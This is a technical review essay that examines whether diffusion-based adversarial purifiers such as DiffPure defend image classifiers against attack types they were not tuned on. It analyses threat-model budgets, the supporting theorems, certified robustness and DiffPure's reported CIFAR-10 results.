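# Are generative purifiers robust to attacks they were never trained on?

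## What purification does and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial purification defends image classifiers against deliberate tampering. Before the classifier sees an image, a generative model (a model that has learned what natural images look like) partly redraws it, which should remove whatever an attacker has added. The purifier is the generative model together with its sampling procedure. It usually learns from clean images alone. Advocates consider this its great strength, because a purifier that was not trained against one kind of attack should have no special weakness to the others.

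The tampered images, called adversarial examples, look unchanged or nearly so to a person, but the classifier mislabels them. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) tested an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 92.4% of the clean test images correctly, which is its standard accuracy. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, it labelled none correctly, so its robust accuracy under that attack was zero. Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it.

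The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the training images and teaches the classifier to label the altered images correctly. This works moderately well against the kind of attack used in training and badly against others. When Jordan and colleagues trained a classifier on small additions to pixel values, it kept 38.1% accuracy under that attack and 14.0% under one that bends the image. Training on bending gave 0.4% against additions and 23.9% against bending, and training on both gave 36.7% and 24.3%. But training on several attacks only helps with those the developer has thought of, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) points out that nobody may know all the relevant kinds at training time. A purifier that worked without a list of attacks would therefore be very useful.

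### Budgets

A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be and what the attacker knows. Most work uses additive threat models. In these, the attacker turns the image (x₁, …, xₙ) into (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019, *Functional Adversarial Attacks*). The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed.

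A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. With values scaled from 0 to 1, one brightness level is 1/255. The table lists the common budgets and how much change each allows.

| Budget | Rule | Spread evenly over all values | Concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | max \|δᵢ\| ≤ ε | 8 levels each | still at most 8 levels each |
| L2, ε = 0.5 | √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε | 2.3 levels each | one value moves by half its range |
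| L2, ε = 1 | √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε | 4.6 levels each | one value moves by its full range |
| L1, ε = 12 | Σ \|δᵢ\| ≤ ε | 1 level each | 12 values (four whole pixels) go from black to white |

An L-infinity attack therefore tends to look like faint grain over the whole picture, while an L1 attack can look like a few bright specks. The smaller L2 budget lies inside the larger one, but no budget contains one that uses a different norm. A change that uses the full L-infinity allowance everywhere has an L2 length of 1.74 and an L1 length of 96, well outside the other budgets. Flipping four pixels from black to white uses exactly the full L1 budget, but the change has an L2 length of about 3.5 and is more than thirty times the L-infinity limit. So a defence that is excellent within one budget can be useless against attacks that only another budget allows.

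The two L2 budgets are easy to confuse. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the purifier DiffPure, used a budget of 0.5 to compare it with classifiers trained against L2 attacks. The paper's test on unseen threats used a budget of 1, following Laidlaw and colleagues. Accuracy at 0.5 is a rather poor guide to accuracy at 1.

### Moving pixels instead of changing them

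Some changes that people barely notice are very large by any of these rules. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is black on the left and white on the right. If an attacker slides it sideways by one pixel, a column of 32 pixels switches between black and white. Across three color channels, that changes 96 values and gives an L2 length of 9.8, nearly ten times the larger L2 budget.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack that exploits this gap. For each pixel of the new image, the attacker picks a small displacement (Δu, Δv) to the point in the original where the pixel gets its colour, rather than adding anything to the pixel's value. That point usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four nearest ones, giving more weight to the closer ones. Together, the displacements form a flow field. Because the blending is differentiable,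 the attacker can adjust the field by following gradients, just as one would adjust added noise.

A smoothness penalty keeps the result looking natural. The attacker minimises L_adv + τ·L_flow, where L_adv is small when the classifier is fooled, and L_flow is the sum of √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²) over all neighbouring pixels p and q. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 0.05. The penalty depends only on differences between neighbours, so shifting the whole image adds nothing to it, while pulling adjacent pixels apart adds a lot. It doesn't limit how far a pixel may move, but Jordan and colleagues added a limit of 1.6 pixels on CIFAR-10. The "ε = 0.05" that Nie and colleagues report for StAdv also limits the size of the flow, and is easily mistaken for τ because the two happen to have the same usual value.

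StAdv changes an image mostly at edges, where a small displacement swaps one colour for a very different one, and very little on flat backgrounds. Laidlaw and Feizi proposed another non-additive attack, which recolours an image by applying the same function to every pixel, so that all the reds become lighter together, for example.

Attack budgets under different rules have no common unit, so treating two of them as equally severe is partly a matter of convention. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to calibrate them by showing people pairs of larger photographs, for a second each, and asking whether the two were the same. People called 39% of pairs different for L-infinity attacks at 8/255, 11% for L-infinity attacks at 4/255, and 17% for StAdv attacks at 0.05. The baseline was 4%, the share of identical pairs that people called different.

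A real attacker can choose any of these attacks for each image. For that reason, Laidlaw and colleagues also report union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack in a set. A claim to resist "any attack" is a claim about union accuracy. This accuracy can be well below the lowest accuracy on any single attack, because different attacks fool the classifier on different images. One of their classifiers, trained against L2 attacks, scored between 22.8% and 56.6% on five individual attacks, but its union accuracy was 12.3%.

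### How DiffPure cleans an image

Most of the evidence concerns DiffPure, which the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) still lists as the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure adds some noise to the suspect image and then uses the model to remove it, whereas most image generators start from pure noise.

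It begins by adding noise up to a chosen diffusion time t*, on a scale where 0 is the untouched image and 1 is pure noise:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

Here x is the incoming image, attacked or not, the noise is an independent Gaussian draw for every value, and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives a standard schedule, in which the variance added per step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. On that schedule, t* = 0.1 means 100 steps and α is about 0.90, so the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, and on that scale the 8/255 budget is 0.063. The typical noise is therefore about five times larger than the largest change an L-infinity attacker could have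 made to any value.

Next the diffusion model runs in reverse from t* to 0. At each step, a neural network estimates the score, the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. The sampler moves the image in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so a t* of 0.1 takes 100 steps.

Finally an ordinary classifier, with no special training, labels the cleaned image.

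The result depends mostly on t*. Part of the attack survives if t* is too small, but if it is too large, the noise wipes out the image's content along with the attack, and the model fills in something plausible that may belong to another class. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) calls this purification error and uses a toy distribution with peaks at 1 and −1 to illustrate it. A point that starts at 1 can pick up enough noise that the model moves it to −1. Even a good generative model would make this mistake, because both peaks are real data. The procedure is also random at both stages, so the same image can get different labels on different runs, which affects anyone trying to attack it.

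### What "unseen" can mean

The meaning of "unseen" is fairly clear for adversarial training, where it describes an attack the developer did not train on. For purifiers, people use the word in at least three ways, and the quality of the evidence varies greatly among them.

In the weakest sense, an attack is unseen if nobody used it to train the purifier. Nie and colleagues' purifier for CIFAR-10 was a published diffusion model that others had trained to generate images, so every attack is unseen to it in this sense. That isn't evidence of robustness, because an undefended classifier wasn't trained on attacks either.

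In a stricter sense, an attack is unseen only if nobody used it to choose the purifier's settings, including t*. Lee and Kim observe that, because diffusion models train without adversarial examples, proper validation of such settings is in general impossible, but someone still has to choose a value. Nie and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of t* and found that the best value depended on the attack: 0.075 for L-infinity, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for StAdv. (Their main experiments use 0.1 for L-infinity and 0.075 for L2, and they remark that the L2 attack disturbs images least, so the text may have swapped the first two values.) For the test against all three attacks they used a single value, 0.125. A single number can't store the details of an attack the way a trained network can, so tuning t* on an attack probably gives the purifier only a modest advantage against it. But if someone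 chose t* after looking at StAdv results, StAdv would not be unseen in this stricter sense.

People deploying a classifier need a still stricter definition, in which an unseen attack is one the evaluators did not anticipate. StAdv does not qualify, because it was four years old when DiffPure appeared, and Nie and colleagues ran it from public code with its default settings. No benchmark can directly measure robustness to unanticipated attacks, since including an attack means anticipating it. The closest substitute is an attack that other people design after the defence is fixed.

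An attack can be unseen because its norm is new or because its optimiser is new. Jordan and colleagues define a threat model as a function that takes an image and returns the set of permitted alterations. An attack is a procedure for finding a harmful member of that set, and some attacks search the same set better than others. Jordan and colleagues trained a classifier on the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The classifier scored 95.0% against that method, higher than its 90.1% on clean images, but only 0.5% against an attack that took many small steps within the same L-infinity budget of 8/255.

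The threat model had not changed. The harmful images were in the permitted set all along, and the weaker search had missed them. So if a new optimiser breaks a purifier at L-infinity 8/255, the purifier was never robust at that bound. If a purifier withstands every known search under L-infinity and StAdv then breaks it, its robustness is real but does not extend to spatial changes. Both attacks are "unseen" by a clean-trained purifier, so the term alone does not distinguish between these two failures.

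### How attackers search

The attacker's knowledge is part of the threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing of the internals and may only be able to submit images and observe the output. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, including the purifier, so an attack that uses only the classifier's weights is not adaptive. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.6% against adversarial examples made for the bare classifier, about the same as on clean images, but fell to 70.6% under an adaptive attack with the same budget.

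Most white-box attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classifier's error changes with each value of the image, moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed, and repeats. Under L-infinity one step is

x_next = Π(x + a · sign(∇L))

where L is the classifier's error, a is the step size and Π is the pull back into the permitted set.

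A single gradient is unreliable against a random defence because it reflects only one draw of the noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws, and PGD+EOT is PGD using this averaged gradient. Lee and Kim use 200 updates with 20 draws each, so attacking one image takes 4,000 forward and backward passes through the purifier, each of which runs a large network many times. This is why they, like Nie and colleagues, measured robust accuracy on 512 test images instead of CIFAR-10's full 10,000. At that sample size, a score near 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points from the choice of images alone.

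Computing gradients through a purifier also takes a lot of memory, because the plain method stores every denoising step. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this by running the real purifier forwards but replacing it with a simple function when computing the gradient, usually one that returns its input unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation for mild filters. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) show that blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, whereas diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially. BPDA's gradient therefore doesn't match what a diffusion purifier does.

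AutoAttack is a package of attacks whose fixed settings make results comparable between papers. Its standard version combines four attacks, one of them black-box, and suits deterministic classifiers. A second version, for defences that use randomness, runs two gradient attacks with EOT. Nie and colleagues ran both versions on DiffPure and reported the lower score, since the standard version was sometimes stronger. This was a careful use of the package, but Lee and Kim later found that PGD+EOT with better gradients was stronger than AutoAttack.

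## The case that purifiers are robust to any attack by construction

A purifier trained only on clean images is trained without attacks or the classifier it will protect, so there is no obvious reason for it to defend better against added noise than against bent edges. Nie and colleagues give this independence as the reason a purifier can defend an existing classifier against unseen threats without retraining.

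The argument is partly true by definition, because a purifier cannot overfit to attacks it was never trained on. But undefended classifiers are not trained on attacks either, and they are still vulnerable. The argument therefore also requires that moving an image towards natural images removes what the attacker added. Advocates have offered several reasons to expect this, most of which assume something about the attack, usually that it is small.

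### From PixelDefend to DiffPure

Song, Nowozin and colleagues made an early version of this case in *PixelDefend* (2017). They used a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value from the values before it and can therefore assign a probability to a whole image. They hypothesised that adversarial examples lie mostly in low-probability regions, whatever the attack. To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 8 levels with random noise and with four attack methods. The PixelCNN, trained only on clean images, gave the altered images systematically lower probabilities. PixelDefend cleans an image by going through its values one by one and replacing each with the most probable value under the PixelCNN within a fixed distance of the original (16 levels in the CIFAR-10 experiments).

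Song and colleagues called the method agnostic to both the classifier and the attack. They also expected attacks on the whole system to be difficult, partly because the generative model and the classifier have independent parameters. A change that keeps an image probable under the generative model would then rarely also cause a misclassification.

But PixelDefend does make an assumption about the attack. Its 16-level allowance is an L-infinity limit, and Song and colleagues set it above the attacker's budget, which was also L-infinity in all their tests. If an L1 attacker turns four pixels from black to white, their values move by 255 levels, and PixelDefend can move them back by only 16.

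The paper also has an adaptive version, which leaves an image alone if it already looks probable. Song and colleagues set the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks, and they acknowledge that this version is not strictly attack-agnostic. It reached their headline accuracy of 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Plain PixelDefend in front of an ordinary classifier scored 46%, and a better attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced that to 9%.

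*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) removed the limit on how far the purifier can change a pixel value. Its purifier is a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short vector of random numbers z into an image. For an incoming image x, the defence uses gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖². It then passes the closest generated image it finds to the classifier, which never receives the attacker's pixels.

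Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the method can defend against any attack because it assumes no attack model. Their theory shows only that an ideally trained generator would reproduce clean images almost exactly. They hypothesized that it would fail to reproduce the attacker's changes, reasoning that these follow a different distribution from the training images. They tested this hypothesis on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes, using two white-box L-infinity attacks, one white-box L2 attack and a black-box attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats their reasoning almost word for word, but changes "any attack" to "various attack methods".

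Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) introduced noise into the argument in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. They added Gaussian noise to the image before cleaning it and gave two reasons. An attack has to be small to escape notice, so larger noise can "screen out" the attacker's change. The purifier also learned by denoising noisy images, so adding noise makes the input more like its training data. They chose the noise level with a standard rule based on typical distances between images, rather than tuning it on attacks. The rule gave a standard deviation of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This fits the stricter sense of "unseen" better than choosing t* from accuracy under attack.

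Yoon and colleagues wrote that their method had certified robustness over "any threat models". But they computed the certificate only for L2 changes, estimating it from 100 images with 100 noisy copies of each, and all their adversarial attacks were L-infinity. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) nevertheless cites them for the claim that diffusion models are robust to unseen attacks.

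Yoon and colleagues' own results give reason for caution about the screening argument. They also tested the purifier on common corruptions such as blur and bad weather, which are not adversarial but can change an image substantially. Its average accuracy was 80.5% without the added noise and 77.5% with it. On weather corruptions, the undefended classifier scored 86.2% and the noisy purifier 78.0%. They explain that these corruptions have no size limit, so Gaussian noise doesn't screen them effectively. The same would apply to an attacker whose changes are large but inconspicuous.

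A year later Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure. Blau, Kawar and colleagues (2022) proposed a very similar design in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* and made the boldest version of the claim. They call the defence "inherently threat model-agnostic" because both the diffusion model and the classifier learn only from clean images. They argue that the added noise is much larger than the attacker's change and overshadows it. To measure generality, they proposed averaging accuracy over a range of attacks, and separately over the unseen ones. The range covered L-infinity attacks at 8/255 and 16/255 and L2 attacks at 1 and 2, but no spatial or colour changes.

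The claim is still current. In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote in *NADD* that generalising to new attacks without retraining remains largely unsolved for adversarial training, and presented purification as a promising way around the problem. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) concludes that diffusion-based purification neutralises adversarial changes across different threat models. It tested this on classification by purifying AutoAttack images that had reduced an undefended classifier to 0% accuracy. The attack did not take the purifier into account, so the test is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

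Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, make the usual contrast with adversarial training, but they base their design on what attacks normally look like. They measured common attacks and found the changes concentrated in high frequencies, which hold fine detail. Their purifier therefore adds noise mainly there and carries much of the incoming image's low-frequency content, the broad areas of light and dark, through to the output. Although it was trained without adversarial examples, an attacker who changed the low frequencies would benefit from this design. Clean training does not by itself make a defence attack-agnostic, because the design can still rely on knowledge of attacks.

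### The theorem about noise

Nie and colleagues support the screening idea with a theorem, which they number 3.1. Take the distribution of clean images and the distribution of attacked images, and add noise to both by the same forward process. Call the results at time t p_t and q_t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(p_t‖q_t) = ∫ p_t(x) · log[p_t(x) / q_t(x)] dx

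D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. By the theorem, D never increases with t and strictly decreases until p_t and q_t are the same.

The proof works out the rate of change:

dD/dt = −½ · β(t) · ∫ p_t(x) · ‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖² dx

β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and it is positive. The integral is the average squared gap between the scores of the two distributions, which cannot be negative. So the right-hand side is zero or less.

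The attack enters this argument only through q, and the proof requires only that q_t be smooth and fall off quickly at large values. It doesn't matter whether the attacker added grain, bent edges or changed colours, or had full knowledge of the purifier, as long as the attacker commits to an image before the defence draws its noise. The theorem therefore covers as wide a range of attack types as the advocates say.

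The proof does not require q to be a distribution of attacked images. If p is the distribution of cat photographs and q that of dog photographs, the theorem also shows that noise brings the two closer together. Enough noise to erase every possible difference between clean and attacked images would therefore erase the class as well. A defence has to stop adding noise before that point, so its robustness depends on how much of the divergence remains.

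Nie and colleagues observe that the divergence must fall below any chosen threshold at some time t*, but the theorem doesn't give a value for t* and they don't calculate one. They picked t* from measured accuracy. Lee and Kim summarise the theory by saying that noise brings the two distributions close together, so the denoised images are likely to be similar. That follows if the distributions are close at the t* in use, which the theorem doesn't establish. Nguyen and colleagues add that the theorem does not rule out purification error.

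A second theorem in the DiffPure paper bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C + γ · C_s

where δ is the attacker's change, C is slightly more than √(2n) for an image with n values, γ grows with t*, and C_s limits the size of the estimated score. Nie and colleagues use this to explain why t* should not be too large, and it does illustrate that. It doesn't show that purification removes anything. The attacker's full change ‖δ‖ is still there at every t*, and the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where there is no purification at all. At t* = 0.125 on CIFAR-10 the middle term alone is about 34, with pixel values from −1 to 1. Yoon and colleagues' rule for choosing noise implies that two CIFAR-10 photographs typically differ by about 28 on that scale. The bound would be satisfied if the purifier returned a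 picture of something else.

### How much of an attack survives the noise

The following calculation uses DiffPure's settings to quantify the remaining divergence for a single image. It is not a published finding.

Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 purifier uses a diffusion model from the code library for *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), in which β rises in a straight line from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) restates those values and adds that pixel values run from −1 to 1. Integrating β gives

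α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²)

At t* = 0.125, the setting for DiffPure's test on three kinds of attack, α is 0.845.

After the noise step, a clean image x has become a Gaussian cloud centred on √α · x, with variance 1 − α in every value. An attacked image x + δ has become a cloud of the same shape centred on √α · (x + δ). For two such clouds the KL divergence has a simple form:

D = α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α))

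‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, so lengths on the usual scale from 0 to 1 must be doubled. The table applies the formula to several changes to a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring any clipping at black or white. The last two columns show the t* needed to reduce each change to 2.7 nats, the figure in the first row, and how much of the image's contrast would be left.

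| Change | L2 length (0 to 1 scale) | Divergence at t* = 0.125 | t* needed for 2.7 nats | Contrast left at that t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change at the L2 budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 nats | 0.125 | 92% |
| Any change at the L2 budget of 1 | 1 | 11 nats | 0.23 | 76% |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 1.74 | 33 nats | 0.34 | 56% |
| Four pixels go from black to white | 3.46 | 131 nats | 0.47 | 32% |
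| Every value brightens by 0.1 | 5.54 | 336 nats | 0.56 | 21% |
| A half-black, half-white image slides by one pixel | 9.80 | 1,050 nats | 0.65 | 12% |

An observer who knows both the clean image and the attacked one could try to guess which of them a single noisy image came from. The best possible guess would be right 88% of the time at 2.7 nats and 99% of the time at 11 nats. At 33 nats, it would be wrong about once in 40,000 tries. So for a full L-infinity attack, the noisy image still contains almost all the evidence of the attack.

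This is consistent with the observation that the noise is several times larger than the attack, because that observation compares them one pixel value at a time. At this t*, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.39 in each value, while an L-infinity attack contributes at most 0.058 after scaling. But the noise is spread independently over 3,072 directions and moves the image by only about 0.39 along any one of them. The attack's whole length, about 3.2, lies along a single direction, where the attack is eight times larger than the noise.

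The formula depends on the attack only through its L2 length. A fine grain and a smooth tint of equal length leave the same divergence, so the noise step is agnostic to the direction in which the attacker moved the image, though the distance matters a great deal. The attacks that adversarial training misses, such as small shifts and overall changes of colour, can be the ones with large L2 lengths.

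These figures are upper limits on the divergence in Nie and colleagues' theorem, which compares whole distributions of images. That divergence can't exceed the average of the single-image divergences, and it could be much lower, because a noisy attacked cat may look just like the noisy version of some other natural cat. A change that survives the noise can also be harmless. An ordinary classifier may still label a slightly brighter photograph correctly, and the denoising step may remove whatever change remains. The calculation does rule out the explanation that noise alone hides any attack at the usual settings. If purifiers are robust to large changes, the denoiser or the classifier must be responsible.

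### What a perfect denoiser would do

There is some theory about the denoiser as well. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, a paper whose first author also led the work on StAdv, asked what the reverse process would produce if the score estimates were exact. Starting from an attacked image x_a, scaled to match time t but with no further noise added, the chance of ending at a given image x is proportional to

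p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²)), with σ² = (1 − α)/α

The first factor favours natural images, and the second favours images close to x_a in L2 distance. So the output is always natural and usually close to the input.

They then simplified by taking the single most probable output. Let x₀ be the original and x′ an image with a different label. The output prefers x₀ to x′ as long as

δ · (x′ − x₀) < σ² · log[p(x₀)/p(x′)] + ‖x′ − x₀‖²/2

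The left-hand side measures only the part of the attacker's change that points from the original image towards the rival image. Grain that does not resemble a difference between natural photographs adds almost nothing to it, whichever norm the attacker used. I think this is a better argument for generality than the one about noise. It implies that a perfect denoiser would be unaffected by most attacks because they do not lead towards another natural image.

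The distances are encouraging too. If the two images are equally probable, the attacker has to cover half the distance between them. By Yoon and colleagues' figure, that half is typically about 7 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is four times the length of a full L-infinity attack. But some images have a close neighbour in another class, and if the original is an unusual photograph, the logarithm can be very negative. In these cases, a small perturbation can be enough even against a perfect denoiser.

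Real purifiers, though, use a learned score. Xiao and colleagues relate the gap between the exact and the learned reverse process to the training error, averaged over noisy versions of clean images. A low average error is compatible with many inputs where the network's estimate is wrong in a way that helps an attacker, and an adaptive attacker searches for those inputs. The more of the attack that survives the noise, the further the input can be from anything the network was trained on. Training on clean images avoids favouring one kind of attack, but it also leaves the network's errors uncorrected on the inputs that attacks produce.

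### What has been proved

For L2 changes there is a real guarantee, and it covers every attack, including ones that nobody has invented. It comes from randomised smoothing, a technique older than diffusion purifiers. The defence makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then no change with an L2 length below

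R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The reason is the same overlap of Gaussian clouds as above. A small shift of the cloud can move only a limited amount of probability from one label to another, so a large enough majority survives any small shift.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the majority would be too small to be useful. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, solved this by putting a ready-made diffusion model in front of the classifier to denoise the images. They chose the diffusion time at which σ² = (1 − α)/α, denoised each copy in a single step, and classified the result. This was more accurate than denoising gradually. They argue that the first step already has all the available information about the image,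 and that later steps can only destroy some of it by adding new noise.

Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each CIFAR-10 image, which takes about two minutes at the reported speed of 825 images a second. Their diffusion model and classifier were both trained on clean images, and the classifier also had extra pretraining data. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are correctly labelled and provably stay so, was 76.7% at a radius of 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1. Fine-tuning the classifier raised certified accuracy at 0.5 to 65.5%.

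DensePure uses the gradual reverse process instead, repeats it 40 times for each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Its certified accuracy was 64.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 37.4% at a radius of 1. The DensePure paper lists the one-step method at 56.2% for a radius of 0.5, but Carlini and colleagues report 63.0%, so the improvement at that radius is either 8.4 or 1.6 percentage points.

Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, these numbers cannot be lowered by a stronger optimiser. The guarantee also covers spatial and colour changes that keep the image within the L2 radius, but most of the attacks in the usual tests fall outside it.

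An L-infinity attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, and a change of size e in each has an L2 length of e√3072. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees protection only against L-infinity changes of up to 0.5/√3072, or 2.3/255. For a given L1 budget, the L2 length is greatest when the attacker puts the entire budget into a single value. The two lengths are then equal, so the guarantee covers an L1 budget of up to 0.5.

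| Norm | Largest budget covered by an L2 radius of 0.5 | Usual test budget | L2 radius needed to cover the test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 or 1 |
| L-infinity | 2.3/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| L1 | 0.5 | 12 | 3.46 |

The guarantee matches the smaller L2 test budget exactly. The L-infinity budget is about 3.5 times larger than the guarantee covers, and the L1 budget is 24 times larger. The largest radius in either paper's CIFAR-10 results is 1, which corresponds to only 4.6/255 in L-infinity. The proof doesn't cover attacks beyond the radius, though the defence may still withstand them.

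DiffPure has no such certificate, as Xiao and colleagues point out. It labels an image after one random run, but the guarantee is for a majority vote. A voting version at t* = 0.125 would have noise of σ = 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. If all its errors went to one rival class, certifying a radius of 0.5 would require the right label in at least 99% of runs, and a radius of 1 would allow about one error in 700,000 runs. Covering the full L-infinity budget would require an error rate too low to verify by sampling.

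More noise would extend the radius but reduce ordinary accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' models falls from 88.1% at the noise setting that is best for a radius of 0.5 to 77.0% at the setting that is best for a radius of 1.

The conversion is worse for larger pictures, because an L-infinity attacker has more values to change. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 150,528 values per image at the resolution Carlini and colleagues used. Covering the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255 would take an L2 radius of about 6.1. The largest radius they report is 3, which covers about 2/255, and they certify 13.1% of images at that radius.

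## DiffPure's test against three kinds of attack

The proofs for purifiers cover far less than the L-infinity, L1 and spatial budgets that researchers use in practice, so the claim of general robustness depends on measurements. The most cited measurement comes from the DiffPure paper, where Nie and colleagues attacked a single purifier on CIFAR-10 in three ways.

### The experiment

Nie and colleagues put the purifier in front of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and set t* to 0.125. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255, make any change with an L2 length of up to 1, or bend the image with StAdv at a bound of 0.05. They used AutoAttack for the two norms and Laidlaw and colleagues' public code for StAdv, with 20 noise draws per gradient. Their evaluation script, NVIDIA's *eval_sde_adv.py* (2022), runs StAdv for 100 iterations, so attacking one image takes about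 2,000 gradient computations.

Each gradient must pass back through 125 denoising steps. To avoid storing them all, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation that retraces the denoising path and builds up the gradient. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. They checked the method on a one-dimensional example with a known exact gradient, and the error shrank as the steps got smaller. However, other researchers later found the method unreliable on real purifiers.

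Laidlaw and colleagues trained three of the baseline classifiers against one kind of attack each. The others use perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which the same group designed for unseen attacks. PAT trains on altered images whose LPIPS distance from the originals stays within a limit. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person by passing both through a neural network and measuring the L2 distance between the network's normalised internal activations. In the PAT-self version, that network is the classifier being trained.

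*ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2021) introduced Adv. CRAIG and Adv. GradMatch, two faster versions of PAT. After a warm-up on all the data, both methods train on 40% of the images, chosen so that their weighted gradients approximate the gradient over the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 1,683 minutes to under 800 and lowered average accuracy against unseen attacks by two points or less.

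The table gives the percentage of images that each defence classified correctly, as Nie and colleagues report it.

| Defence | Clean images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training, StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| PAT-self | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
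| Adv. CRAIG | 83.2 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 49.6 |
| Adv. GradMatch | 83.1 | 39.2 | 34.1 | 48.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure has the highest score in every column. It beats each specialist even on the attack that specialist was trained on, by 21.0 points for L-infinity, 23.1 for L2 and 1.1 for StAdv. The specialists do very badly on attacks they weren't trained on, especially the StAdv specialist, which has almost no defence against added noise.

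DiffPure's lead over the StAdv specialist is too small to show that it does better on this attack. Nie and colleagues give DiffPure's score as 55.0 ± 0.7, but according to the instructions with their code, the error bars come from different random seeds on a fixed set of images. They therefore don't include the standard error of about 2.2 points that comes from the choice of 512 test images.

### Where the gains of 30, 36 and 5.4 points come from

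Nie and colleagues summarise the table as improvements over the best earlier defences against unseen threats of 30 points for L-infinity, 36 for L2 and 5.4 for StAdv. Each figure is DiffPure's lead over the highest-scoring version of PAT in that column. That version is PAT-self for L2 (70.9 − 34.9) and Adv. CRAIG, which was designed to save training time, for L-infinity (70.0 − 40.0) and StAdv (55.0 − 49.6).

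The baseline scores came from other papers, and at least one baseline's scores seem to have been miscopied. Dolatabadi and colleagues give Adv. CRAIG 39.98% under L2 and 33.94% under L-infinity, but Nie and colleagues' table reverses them. The original order also fits the pattern for PAT-self, which does better under L2 than under L-infinity. If the two scores are swapped back, DiffPure leads by about 36 points under L-infinity and 31 under L2, so the headline claim of "up to 36" still holds, but for L-infinity rather than L2.

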